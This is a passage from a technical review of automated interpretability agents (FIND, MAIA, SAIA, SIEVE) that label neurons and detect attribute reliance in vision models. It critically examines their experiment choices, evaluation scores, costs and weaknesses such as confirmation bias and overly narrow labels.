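The best agent failed to describe 48% of FIND's functions adequately. Measured performance depended on how strict the test was. GPT-4's code passed for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions, but its descriptions of the string functions scored 0.82 on the more lenient multiple-choice test.

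Agents also missed nearly all the exceptions in the relation functions, although they were told there might be some and asked to describe any they found. In MIT CSAIL's article, Rott Shaham says the likely cause is too little sampling where a function behaves irregularly. That is plausible for an exception like South America, which has 12 of roughly 195 countries, because an agent that tries five countries at random will miss it about 73% of the time.

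But some of the exceptions are much larger. One covers countries in Asia, which are about a quarter of all countries, so five random countries would include at least one Asian country about three-quarters of the time. Other functions return "undefined" for every male head of state or every herbivorous animal. Agents must sometimes have tested inputs like these, so they may have seen the odd result and dismissed it. That would be understandable, because Vicuna gets about one input in eleven wrong even when it applies a relation normally, and a single "undefined" could be one of those errors. Testing a second Asian country would usually show whether it was.

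The scores barely reflect this failure, because only two of the ten test questions for a function with an exception come from the exception. A description that ignores it can still do well. The evaluator scored the relation functions with exceptions slightly higher than those without. GPT-4's score of 0.92 on relations is therefore weak evidence of whether it noticed the exceptions.

### Tests with newer models

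These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and the interpretability group at MIT CSAIL lists no rerun on its website. Few other benchmarks measure the same thing. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) notes that earlier tests of rule learning mostly give the model a fixed set of evidence, so the model doesn't have to choose what to try.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o on three types of hidden system: short programs that process lists, rules for generating strings of letters, and an equation from economics. When GPT-4o received only random examples, it stopped improving after about ten, while a Bayesian algorithm kept improving with up to 100. GPT-4o did keep improving when it started with ten examples and then chose its own queries.

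Geng and colleagues then gave the same queries and answers to a fresh run of GPT-4o, which did worse than the run that had chosen them. Llama-3.3-70B also did little better with GPT-4o's queries than with random examples, and did better with its own. The queries seem to have helped mainly the model that was using them to test its own hypothesis. But the fresh run also lacked the written analysis that had led to each query, so some of the benefit may come from reasoning in writing and not from choosing the tests. In a separate comparison, writing an analysis before querying raised GPT-4o's score on the letter rules from 24.1 to 34.7 out of 100.

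Narrow search also appears in other tasks. In the board game *Concept*, players guess a hidden word or phrase from clues. *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025) reports that language models needed fewer guesses than people when both found the answer, but often kept a wrong idea where people would revise it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps to explore an environment with no task, then counted how many of its important places, objects and states they had found. Existing models explored poorly, and in some cases their exploration made a second agent worse at later tasks.

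*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models on reconstructing hidden game-playing programs. A model first observes the program playing 20 matches and can then write its own opponents to see how the program reacts. The best of the twelve models, GPT-5, closed 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the hidden one.

Rahmani and colleagues compared watching alone with watching plus experiments for four of the models. They measured the average difference between the reconstructed program's moves and the real one's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding experiments reduced this difference by 0.052 for DeepSeek v4 Pro and 0.013 for GPT-5, and barely changed it on average for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B. Each model had only one run per program, and repeat runs of Gemma gave quite different scores in three of the five games, so GPT-5's gain could easily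 be due to chance.

The matches serve much the same purpose as FIND's exemplars, so it isn't surprising that experiments add little to them on average. The experiments also varied a lot in quality. In a game where snakes compete for food, GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoids walls and other snakes, so that the match would last longer and the hidden program would face more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that does nothing, which gives the hidden program little to react to. Like "apple" and "dog", such an opponent is an easy first thing to try.

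## MAIA: choosing experiments on neurons in vision models

FIND's agents often failed to find any word that got a response. MAIA, the same group's agent for vision models, has an easier start because it can ask for a neuron's exemplar images. It then has to work out which of the many things in those images the neuron responds to.

### How an investigation runs

MAIA consists of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, and a set of tools. Its instructions contain documentation for the tools and a task, such as describing a single neuron. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham and colleagues ran it on neurons from three vision models. ResNet-152 classifies photographs, DINO learned from images without labels, and the image half of CLIP learned to match images with captions.

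For each experiment, GPT-4V writes a short Python program that calls one or more tools. Separate code runs the program and returns the neuron's activation for each image, along with a copy of the image darkened except where the neuron responded most. GPT-4V reads these results, revises its hypotheses and writes another program. Finally, it writes a description of the neuron and a short label.

| Tool | What it does |
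|---|---|
| Exemplars | Finds the 15 images in the ImageNet photograph collection that activate the neuron most |
| Image generation | Makes new images from written prompts, using Stable Diffusion |
| Image editing | Makes an image from a prompt, then changes it according to an instruction, using InstructPix2Pix |
| Description | Asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing about the earlier experiments, what the highlighted regions show or have in common |
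| Log | Saves results for later experiments |

The log matters because MAIA chooses which results to save in it, and later experiments can't use results that weren't saved. If MAIA saved only the results that fitted its favourite hypothesis, the log would be one-sided. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a later agent, SAIA, which has tools based on MAIA's but can also reuse variables from earlier experiments.

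### How the tools steer the choice

MAIA often asks for the exemplars first. The documentation encourages this by describing them as representing "the typical behavior of the neuron on real images", which overstates what they show, since they are only the top 0.03% of the 50,000 ImageNet images that MAIA searches.

After that, MAIA mostly varies what it saw in the exemplars. The documentation contains good sample experiments for it to imitate. In one, a dog stands on the grass and an edit replaces the dog with a lion. In another, a fox and a rabbit watch a film under a starry sky, then one edit replaces the rabbit with a bear and the next makes the sun rise. Because each edit changes only one thing, a difference in activation is fairly easy to interpret.

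According to its documentation, MAIA's editing tool starts from an image that it generates from MAIA's prompt, so MAIA can't use it to edit the exemplars themselves. If a neuron responds to the weave of a fabric and MAIA describes the exemplar as "a man in a grey jacket", the generated jacket may not have the weave. In that case, editing the image won't show that the weave mattered.

The image models also fail on some of the most useful tests. To test whether a neuron responds to flags or to flagpoles, MAIA needs an image of a flagpole without a flag, but Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion sometimes draws the flag anyway. A neuron that responds to flags would then activate strongly, and MAIA could wrongly conclude that the pole alone activates it. InstructPix2Pix has similar trouble removing objects, and sometimes changes too much or too little of the image. MAIA is therefore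 instructed to replace things instead of removing them, for example to swap a bow tie for a plain shirt. This helps, but the edits still fail occasionally.

### The neuron that responded to a bow tie

MIT CSAIL describes an investigation of one neuron whose exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA proposed that the neuron responds to facial expressions, chins or neckties. It then tested each idea with generated and edited images. In one experiment, adding a bow tie to an image of a face increased the neuron's response.

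This test was diagnostic because adding a bow tie barely changes the expression or the chin, so neither of those hypotheses predicts an increase. The table compares it with three other possible tests and adds a fourth hypothesis, formal clothes, which fits the exemplars as well as the other three do.

| Test | Expressions | Chins | Ties | Formal clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another man in a suit and tie | high | high | high | high |
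| Add a bow tie to a face | no change | no change | rises | rises |
| A bow tie on a dog | low | low | high | unclear |
| An empty suit jacket, no tie | low | low | low | high |

MAIA would learn nothing new from another image of a man in a suit and tie. The bow tie on a face counts against expressions and chins but can't distinguish ties from formal clothes, which the empty jacket can do. A bow tie on a dog would also be useful, because a high activation would show that the neuron doesn't need a human face. The MAIA paper has a similar experiment, with a bow tie on a pet and on a child.

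Rott Shaham told MIT CSAIL that the approach lets the team "determine the specific cause of the neuron's activity". A single edit can't quite do that, because the editing tool might have drawn a collar along with the bow tie, and the neuron might respond to chins as well as ties. But MAIA did choose a test that two of its three hypotheses could have failed, which most of Wason's students did not do.

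### Dogs and their backgrounds

The best evidence that MAIA's experiments are worth running comes from a different task, which uses the Spawrious dataset of images of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed tends to appear against a particular background, such as snow or jungle, and in the test images the pairings change. A neuron that seems to detect a breed may instead detect the background, and its exemplars won't show which of the two it detects.

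Rott Shaham and colleagues took 50 informative neurons from the last layer of a small classifier trained on this dataset. MAIA ran experiments on each and kept the 22 it judged to respond to a breed regardless of the background. The team then trained a simple classifier on only those 22 neurons and measured its accuracy on the test images.

| Neurons used | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 512 | 73.1% |
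| All the candidates | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice | 22 | 70.5% |
| Standard statistical selection | 22 | 75.7% |
| GPT-4V, from exemplars only | 23 | 69.0% |
| MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |

The last two rows matter most. GPT-4V did no better than a random choice when it judged neurons from their exemplars, but did much better when it could run experiments. MAIA often generated images of all four breeds in different settings, and if a neuron's exemplars all had the same background, it tested that background. The statistical method reached 86.5% with 22 neurons when given a small set of images with balanced backgrounds, so MAIA's experiments helped about as much as better data would have.

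The prompt for this task did not say which backgrounds went with which breeds, but it did define the two kinds of neuron that MAIA had to tell apart. The task therefore shows that MAIA can choose a diagnostic test when it is given the competing explanations. When it describes an ordinary neuron, it has to generate those explanations itself.

### Stopping after one good image

MAIA sometimes stops testing too early after an unusually successful experiment. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that when a generated image activates a neuron more than the exemplars do, MAIA may treat that image as showing what the neuron responds to and give a label specific to it, without checking whether a more general label would fit. In their example, MAIA generated one such image, of an underwater scene, then wrote an overly specific description with no further tests. They say this happens sometimes but don't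 report how often.

They call this confirmation bias, but MIT CSAIL's article describes two separate faults. MAIA sometimes wrongly confirms its initial hypothesis, and it sometimes draws a premature conclusion from a single experiment. The underwater case looks more like the second, because MAIA seems to have dropped a broader hypothesis for a narrower one as soon as it saw a high number.

MAIA's mistake in the underwater case was also the opposite of a shallow explanation, because MAIA went beyond the obvious summary of the exemplars and gave a label that was too narrow. A shallow explanation stops at the obvious summary, such as "people in formal clothes" for the bow-tie neuron, and may be too broad. An agent can avoid that by thinking of a rival explanation and testing it. As with the guesses of Wason's students, only a test outside the label, such as the same subject on dry land, could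 expose the underwater mistake.

MAIA may not have needed a new image to test the label. If some of the neuron's exemplars had nothing to do with water, they already contradicted it. The image with the highest activation shows one combination of things that is enough to activate a neuron, but it doesn't show which of them are necessary.

The design of the log may contribute to the problem. Once MAIA has requested the exemplars, the log can include a reminder to keep experimenting if MAIA's own images score below a threshold, which presumably depends on how strongly the exemplars activated the neuron. The reminder is a sensible way to keep MAIA from giving up too early, but it disappears when an image scores above the threshold, which is when MAIA tends to stop too soon. A better rule would also have MAIA test a few images that the current label excludes.

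### A second pair of eyes

The description tools are MAIA's main defence against confirmation bias. Someone who expects a neuron to respond to neckties may mistake a scarf in an image for a necktie. The tools use a fresh copy of GPT-4V that isn't given the hypotheses or earlier results, so neither can influence its descriptions.

This is a good way to catch misread images, but it wouldn't have helped much in the underwater case, because a fresh copy would presumably have described the image correctly as underwater. MAIA's mistake was to stop experimenting, and the description tools don't propose new experiments.

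MAIA also decides when to ask for a fresh description. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that it does this when earlier hypotheses have failed or when the images are complicated. But confirmation bias is a greater danger when a hypothesis seems to be succeeding, and MAIA then has little reason to ask. Requiring a fresh description before the final label would be an easy change.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the tools reduce confirmation bias. The paper reports experiments that remove the exemplars or the image generator, but none that remove the description tools.

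### MAIA against eight researchers

Rott Shaham and colleagues also recruited eight interpretability researchers to do MAIA's job. They used the same task prompt, wrote programs with the same tools and answered in the same format. They labelled a quarter of the neurons in each layer, one researcher per neuron, and took a median of 7 interactions per neuron and as many as 39 for difficult ones.

To score the labels, the team gave GPT-4 three labels for each neuron, one from MAIA, one from a researcher and one from MILAN, an older one-shot labeller. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones, making a pool of 42. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts from the pool that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. An image generator drew the pictures, and the team measured the neuron's activation on each.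 If a label is good, the pictures that fit it should activate the neuron strongly. The table gives the average activation for those pictures.

| Subject model | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA scored higher than MILAN on all three models. It scored lower than the researchers on ResNet-152, about the same on DINO and slightly higher on CLIP. But MAIA's averages cover 100 neurons per model, while the researchers' cover only about 25, so small differences could come from which neurons the researchers were given.

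The DINO result is also doubtful. Averaging the published figures for each layer, weighted by the number of neurons, gives the published 1.93 for MAIA but about 2.75 for the researchers, instead of the published 1.97. One of the published numbers is probably wrong, and the researchers may have had a clear lead.

The results also differ greatly between layers, which the averages don't show. In the first block of ResNet-152, the mean activation was 0.78 for pictures that fitted MAIA's labels and 0.69 for unrelated ones, so those labels barely predicted activation. In the last block, the means were 7.10 and 1.74.

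To test MAIA on neurons whose behavior was known, the team built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Online workers saw the true answer and two labels, and chose the label that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's label to a researcher's 53% of the time and to MILAN's 73%.

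The 53% is best read as a tie. The researchers labelled about 21 of the synthetic neurons, and ten workers judged each comparison. If that makes about 210 judgements, the margin of error is around seven percentage points, much wider than the 0.1 points reported in the paper.

These comparisons cover only final labels, not the hypotheses that MAIA and the researchers considered. A researcher who considered six explanations and ruled out five would get the same score as MAIA if it guessed the right one immediately. The comparisons therefore can't show whether MAIA considers more or fewer obvious explanations than people do.

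The scoring also does little to penalise labels that are too narrow, as in the underwater example. A narrow label leads to pictures that fit it closely, and those may well get the highest activations of all. Pooling the prompts helps with labels that leave something out. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but the label mentions only trains, a picture of a dog might count as unrelated and get a high activation, which would count against the label. But this works only if another label mentioned dogs and the selector picks that prompt over the many others unrelated to trains.

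Human scores on tests like this can be hard to interpret. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that explains features of Gemma-2, a Google language model. The agent matched the scores of a one-shot labeller, and human experts with a full set of tools scored below both. Perhaps the experts wrote worse explanations, but the scores may also depend on something other than the quality of the explanation.

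### How much each source of images helps

Rott Shaham and colleagues repeated the test on the quarter of neurons that the researchers had labelled, changing which images MAIA could use. In one version they removed the image tools, in another they removed the exemplars, and in a third they replaced Stable Diffusion with the newer DALL-E 3. MAIA still worked when either the tools or the exemplars were missing, but it did worse on average. It did best when it started with exemplars and followed up with generated images.

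The preprint reports average activations by image source. It doesn't specify whether the Stable Diffusion figures are for MAIA with or without the exemplars, so those figures are only a rough guide.

| Source of images | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet exemplars only | 3.53 | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Stable Diffusion | 3.56 | 1.98 | 3.62 |
| DALL-E 3 | 4.64 | 1.88 | 4.34 |

The exemplars alone did as well as Stable Diffusion on ResNet-152 but much worse on CLIP. DALL-E 3 greatly improved results on two of the three models. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them.

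That fits the trouble with flagpoles, but another possible reason is that DALL-E 3 also generates the images used to score the labels in the published version of the paper. This may favor labels that MAIA based on a neuron's responses to DALL-E 3 images. The underwater mistake also had no obvious connection to image quality, and a better image generator could make it more common by producing more images that activate the neuron more strongly than the exemplars do.

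### A stricter test against cheaper methods

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested MAIA by measuring the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all the images in a large collection. This test penalises narrow labels because it includes images that activate the neuron only weakly.

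To see the difference, suppose that a neuron responds equally to every dog, that dogs appear in 10% of images, and that one dog in ten is swimming. The label "dogs" has a correlation of 1. For a label that covers a share t of images, all of them within the share n that activate the neuron, the correlation is

r = √( t(1 − n) / (n(1 − t)) )

For "swimming dogs", t is 0.01 and n is 0.1, so r is about 0.30. On the MAIA paper's test, "swimming dogs" would score as well as "dogs", because every picture of a swimming dog activates the neuron.

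Oikarinen and colleagues replaced MAIA's GPT-4V with the newer GPT-4o and compared MAIA with four other methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Checking every image by hand would have cost about $600 per label, so they picked 90 images per label that were likely to affect the result and corrected for this selection. For each image, two online workers marked whether it contained the concept.

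| Method | Average correlation | Time for one layer of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 | 1 hour |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 | 5 minutes |
| MAIA | 0.125 | 255 hours |
| INVERT | 0.122 | 1 hour |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 | 55 hours |

MAIA came third, but the bottom three methods scored too close together to rank. On ResNet-50 alone, it came last. The best method, Linear Explanations, runs no experiments. It scores concepts from a fixed list by how well they predict the neuron's activation over its whole range, and in this comparison it could use only one concept per neuron.

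Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons for MAIA's result. MAIA concentrates on the images with the highest activations, so its labels are often too specific, and the quality of its labels varies a lot from neuron to neuron. The first reason fits the underwater case well. MAIA starts from the strongest responses and looks for images that produce even stronger ones, so it collects little evidence about how the neuron behaves at lower activations. Adding a few images with middling activations to the exemplars would probably help.

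The comparison may be slightly unfair to MAIA. Linear Explanations gets its concept labels from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the evaluation also used SigLIP to choose which images the workers saw. The workers weren't experts, which could favour simple labels. But Linear Explanations still came first when the team left SigLIP out of the step that combines the workers' answers. MAIA also beat MILAN in the team's automated screening, as it had in the original paper, so the two evaluations disagree less than they seem to, because MILAN was a weak baseline.

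### What it costs to study a neuron

Running MAIA cost Oikarinen and colleagues about $65 for 100 neurons of the ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 neurons of the transformer. Those totals include rerunning MAIA on about 10 and 20 neurons respectively, because the first run ended with no description. They also tried three free models in place of GPT-4o, but these often wrote code that didn't run, lost track of the images in long prompts and could take only one image at a time.

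Labelling a neuron costs about a dollar, which is cheap compared with a researcher's time. At those rates, labelling all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer would cost about $1,300, and all 3,072 in the transformer layer about $3,600. Sparse autoencoders can have far more features. Labelling a million features at 65 cents each would cost $650,000, and at 255 hours per 2,048 neurons it would take one graphics card about 14 years. Prices have probably changed since 2025 and many cards can share the work, but CLIP-Dissect is about 3,000 times faster.

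It makes sense to use an agent like MAIA only on components that have already been selected. *AnyBottle* does this when building an image classifier that relies on a small number of concepts. A statistical procedure first reduces thousands of candidate features to a few dozen, and a version of MAIA then names them. *AnyBottle* still recommends that a person check the names, which is realistic for a few dozen features but not for thousands.

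Another option is to label every neuron with a method that takes little compute and send MAIA only the doubtful cases. Rott Shaham and colleagues similarly suggest using MILAN's labels as a starting point for MAIA's experiments. But doubtful cases are hard to identify. In the dog dataset, a label naming a breed would have fitted the exemplars of a background neuron, and it would mostly have fitted more training images too. So whoever chooses the neurons for MAIA needs some reason to suspect such a label before the experiments begin.

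## SAIA: an agent that re-examines its first conclusion

MAIA can stop whenever its confidence in a label is high enough, without first testing that label. SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent), which the same MIT group published in October 2025, must test each conclusion on new images and go back to experimenting if the results don't fit.

SAIA also has a narrower task than MAIA. Given a model that recognises a known object, such as a vase, it looks for attributes that change the model's score while the object stays in the picture. For example, a vase detector might give higher scores to vases with flowers in them, so it may miss empty vases. This dependence on other attributes is called attribute reliance.

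### The two stages

The first stage works much like MAIA's loop, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4V. Unlike MAIA, SAIA can edit the exemplars, so it can, for example, change the highest-scoring real photograph from day to night.

SAIA's prompt, which *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* prints in full, instructs it to test every hypothesis on its list. The prompt also suggests what to consider: settings, demographics such as age and gender, technical factors such as lighting, and accidental correlations. Its two sample answers describe a dog detector that responds more strongly to white dogs and a surfboard detector that responds more strongly to beaches. SAIA therefore starts with a better idea of what the answer might look like than an agent studying an arbitrary neuron.

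In the second stage, a separate language model reads SAIA's conclusion and writes prompts for 20 images of the object, ten with the attribute and ten without it. If the conclusion is right, the images with the attribute should score high and the others low. An image generator makes the images, and the subject model scores them. SAIA keeps its conclusion if the gap between the two average scores exceeds a set threshold. Otherwise, it starts a new search.

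Before that search, Claude looks at the 20 images with their scores, along with ten exemplars. The prompt attributes the conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make Claude more willing to criticise it. It also includes an instruction to group all the high-scoring images, whichever set they came from, and look for what they share. Claude can therefore get a new hypothesis from an image that scored high when it should have scored low. Claude then writes a new list, and the first stage starts again.

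SAIA runs for at most ten rounds and then returns the conclusion that best fits the scores. Most runs end after two to four rounds. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3.

### From classrooms to children

In the published example, SAIA studies a teddy-bear detector and first concludes that it prefers teddy bears in educational settings. The poster for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* shows three test images of bears in educational settings, which scored 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41, and three of bears elsewhere, which scored 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44. The bears in educational settings scored higher on average, so the conclusion might have passed a more lenient threshold. But one of them scored lower than all three bears elsewhere.

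Two of the six images scored around 0.75 and the other four around 0.45, which suggests that the detector was responding to something present in only those two. On reflection, SAIA identified it as a child interacting with the bear. Educational scenes without people scored only moderately, and changing the surroundings of a lone bear made little difference. SAIA seems to have first attributed the high scores to the classroom when they were due to the children in it.

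The example ends with "child interaction" as the refined hypothesis for the next round. The team's benchmark includes a detector that prefers teddy bears with young people. If the example uses that detector, SAIA's hypothesis was very close to the right answer.

In the poster's second example, SAIA tests whether a suit detector responds more to black suits or to corporate settings, and first concludes that it's corporate settings. New images contradict this, because some suits in corporate settings score low and some suits elsewhere score high. SAIA then tests the camera angle and the wearer's gender, and reaches its final conclusion that the detector relies on a man wearing the suit. The images that should score high get 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, those that should score low get 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17, and the search ends.

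In both examples, SAIA's first conclusion was about a place and its second was about the people usually found there. The exemplars probably showed both together, so SAIA needed images that showed one without the other.

### Detectors with a planted preference

To find out how often SAIA gets the right answer, the team built 130 detectors with a known attribute reliance. Each one combines two existing models. The first finds the object and gives it a score s, and the second checks for the attribute. The detector's output is then:

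- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the object is absent;
- s if both the object and the attribute are present;
- (1 − α)·s if the object is present without the attribute.

The number α sets the strength of the reliance. Suppose a bird detector relies on beaches and s is 0.8. A bird away from the beach scores 0.08 when α is 0.9 and 0.4 when α is 0.5, so the reliance is easier to overlook at the lower α.

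The detectors cover 18 types of reliance, including colours, materials, settings and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Thirty of the detectors reverse a stereotype, such as one that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Most of the types match a kind of bias mentioned in SAIA's prompt, so the benchmark is a better test of choosing among likely hypotheses than of thinking up unlikely ones.

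The main measure is the predictiveness score. For each conclusion, the team generates ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, then counts how many of the 20 the detector scores as predicted. The comparison includes three methods without reflection:

- a one-shot labeller that sees only the exemplars;
- a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and language model;
- an ensemble that runs the MAIA-style agent ten times and keeps the conclusion with the highest predictiveness score.

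SAIA beat all three at both strengths of reliance, and its average score rose over successive rounds of reflection. The improvement levelled off early with α at 0.9, while the scores with α at 0.5 were lower, fluctuated in the early rounds and took longer to settle. Most runs end by the fourth round, so any later improvement must come from the harder detectors.

The predictiveness score is nearly the same quantity that SAIA uses to decide when to stop, so SAIA has an advantage over the single MAIA-style agent. The ensemble is a fairer comparison because it also selects its answer by that score and gets ten attempts. SAIA's lead over the ensemble suggests that feedback from failed predictions helps more than starting again.

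The team also asked GPT-4 which of two conclusions was closer to the true description. With α at 0.9, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's conclusion to each of the three alternatives 59% to 62% of the time. If GPT-4 chooses at random when two conclusions are equally good, a 60% preference means that the share of detectors on which SAIA did better was about 20 percentage points larger than the share on which it did worse. This improvement is useful, but smaller than readers might expect from the rising curves.

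### Conclusions that pass the test too easily

The trigger can miss a conclusion that is true but incomplete. Suppose SAIA concludes that a bench detector prefers wooden benches. The table shows the average scores SAIA would get under three possibilities for how the detector actually behaves, assuming s is 0.8, α is 0.9 and one image in each group of ten happens to show a beach.

| What the detector prefers | Wooden benches | Other benches | Gap |
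|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden benches | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Benches that are wooden and on a beach | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Benches that are wooden or on a beach | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

If the detector needs both attributes, most of the wooden benches score low, the gap almost disappears and SAIA has to search again. But if either attribute is enough, every wooden bench scores high, and the only sign of a second attribute is one high score among the other benches, which barely changes their average. SAIA would probably stop there without mentioning beaches. The predictiveness score would hardly fall either, since the incomplete conclusion gets 19 of the 20 images right.

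The exemplars could also have revealed the omission, because some of them might show metal benches on beaches. But Claude sees them in the reflection prompt only after the trigger has fired. A simple improvement would be to reopen the search whenever an image that should score low scores high, though this would cause some false alarms when the image generator makes a mistake.

The team tested ten detectors with two attributes, and the results show the expected difference.

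| Detector and agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both attributes, SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Needs both attributes, MAIA-style | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Needs either attribute, SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Needs either attribute, MAIA-style | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

According to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, SAIA failed on the last type because it stopped after finding one attribute. This can explain only one of the four failures, because SAIA found neither attribute in the other three.

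Those three are probably failures of the first stage. When either attribute is enough for a high score, changing only one of them may have no effect. If SAIA changes a wooden bench on a beach to a metal one, the score stays high because of the beach. If it moves the wooden bench indoors, the score stays high because of the wood. SAIA could easily conclude that neither attribute matters, because the score falls only when both change at once.

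SAIA concluded that the bench detector responds more strongly to "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Park benches are often wooden, so this conclusion could pass the test if the contrasting images showed metal benches in offices. But those images would change the style, material and setting together, so they couldn't show which one mattered. The team's conclusion about how CLIP recognises teachers has the same weakness. It combines authority signals with conventional classrooms, and a gap between the two groups of images doesn't show that both are necessary.

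Bias in the image generator can also make a mistake harder to notice. The generator nearly always draws a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". The team took a tie detector that relies on the wearer being a man and varied how often they replaced "a person" with "a man" in SAIA's prompts, from never to always. SAIA found the reliance every time, but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. That makes sense, because SAIA can't tell that men matter until it compares images of men with images of other people. In another experiment, the team replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with an empty string, and SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials.

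SAIA scored lower on the detectors that reverse a stereotype, though reflection still improved its scores on them. The team suggests that Claude's expectations limit which hypotheses it proposes and may lead to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but the image generator has similar biases and may fail to draw the unusual combinations. The lower scores don't show which is the cause.

The team also measured how varied SAIA's hypotheses were. The average similarity between hypotheses about the same detector was 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the true descriptions of all 130 detectors. SAIA therefore doesn't just rephrase one idea. Its hypotheses can still leave out the right answer, however varied they are.

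Another reason for caution is that a conclusion can pass SAIA's test and still explain little about ordinary photographs. SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises scientists partly by their laboratories and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. The team checked five such conclusions on real photographs. Photographs of pedestrians scored 0.49 on average with crosswalks and 0.07 without them. But for SAIA's conclusion about CLIP and wine glasses, the averages were 0.21 with the attribute and 0.20 without it, compared with 0.27 and 0.21 on generated images.

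### A fixed pipeline that checks its labels

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler check. Its method, SIEVE, labels neurons in image classifiers using a fixed sequence of steps, so no agent chooses the experiments.

SIEVE first selects neurons with a clear preference, defined as a 99th-percentile activation more than ten times the median. It takes the 20 images that activate each neuron most, crops them to the part that caused the response, and groups similar crops. CLIP then picks, from a fixed list, the two concepts that best match each group.

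To verify a concept, Stable Diffusion draws images of it and SIEVE calculates the activation rate:

activation rate = generated images that activate the neuron strongly / all generated images

"Strongly" means above the threshold that only 1% of images in the original dataset exceed. SIEVE discards any concept whose activation rate is below the average for all the concepts. For one neuron in ResNet-18, an image classifier, the exemplars suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images of the beards had an activation rate of 0.26 and images of the coat had a rate of 0.98, so SIEVE rejects the first concept. Unlike SAIA, it doesn't use the failed images to propose a better one.

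On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Much of that difference arises because SIEVE's verification step discards low-scoring labels before the average is calculated. For example, if four labels have rates of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, discarding the two below their average of 0.6 raises the average to 0.85 without improving any label. Without the verification step, SIEVE scored 72.9%, which is a better comparison with CLIP-Dissect, though it still covers only the neurons that passed the selection step.

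The final layer allows a more independent check, because each neuron there stands for a known class. Ji and colleagues measured how similar each label was to the class name. With the same list of concepts, SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect scored almost the same (0.791 and 0.787). Removing verification lowered SIEVE's score to 0.766, so verification seems to remove some bad labels.

### What an activation rate can detect

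SIEVE's check uses only positive tests. It measures how often the neuron responds when the concept is present, which is called precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate what precision doesn't measure with a neuron that responds to pets and a dataset containing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of labelled images that activate the neuron | Share of activating images that the label covers |
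|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first column corresponds to the activation rate. It shows that "animal" is too broad, but it can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". The same problem arises with a polysemantic neuron that responds to dogs and trains. The label "dogs" would get a perfect rate, because the check doesn't test what else activates the neuron.

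Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on real neurons. They imitated a label that is too narrow by marking the concept as absent from half of the images that contained it. Precision fell noticeably for only 46% of neurons, compared with almost all of them when they imitated a label that is too broad. A measure close to SAIA's trigger, the difference in average activation between images with and without the concept, did only slightly better on narrow labels, falling noticeably for 60% of neurons.

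SIEVE partly avoids narrow labels by labeling each group of exemplars separately. A neuron that responds to dogs and trains can get both labels if both appear among its top 20 images. But if trains activate the neuron less reliably than dogs, SIEVE may discard the correct label "trains" during verification and keep only "dogs".

An activation rate also can't separate a concept from what an image generator usually draws with it, such as the flags on MAIA's flagpoles. SAIA's contrasting images can help because they keep the object and remove the attribute.

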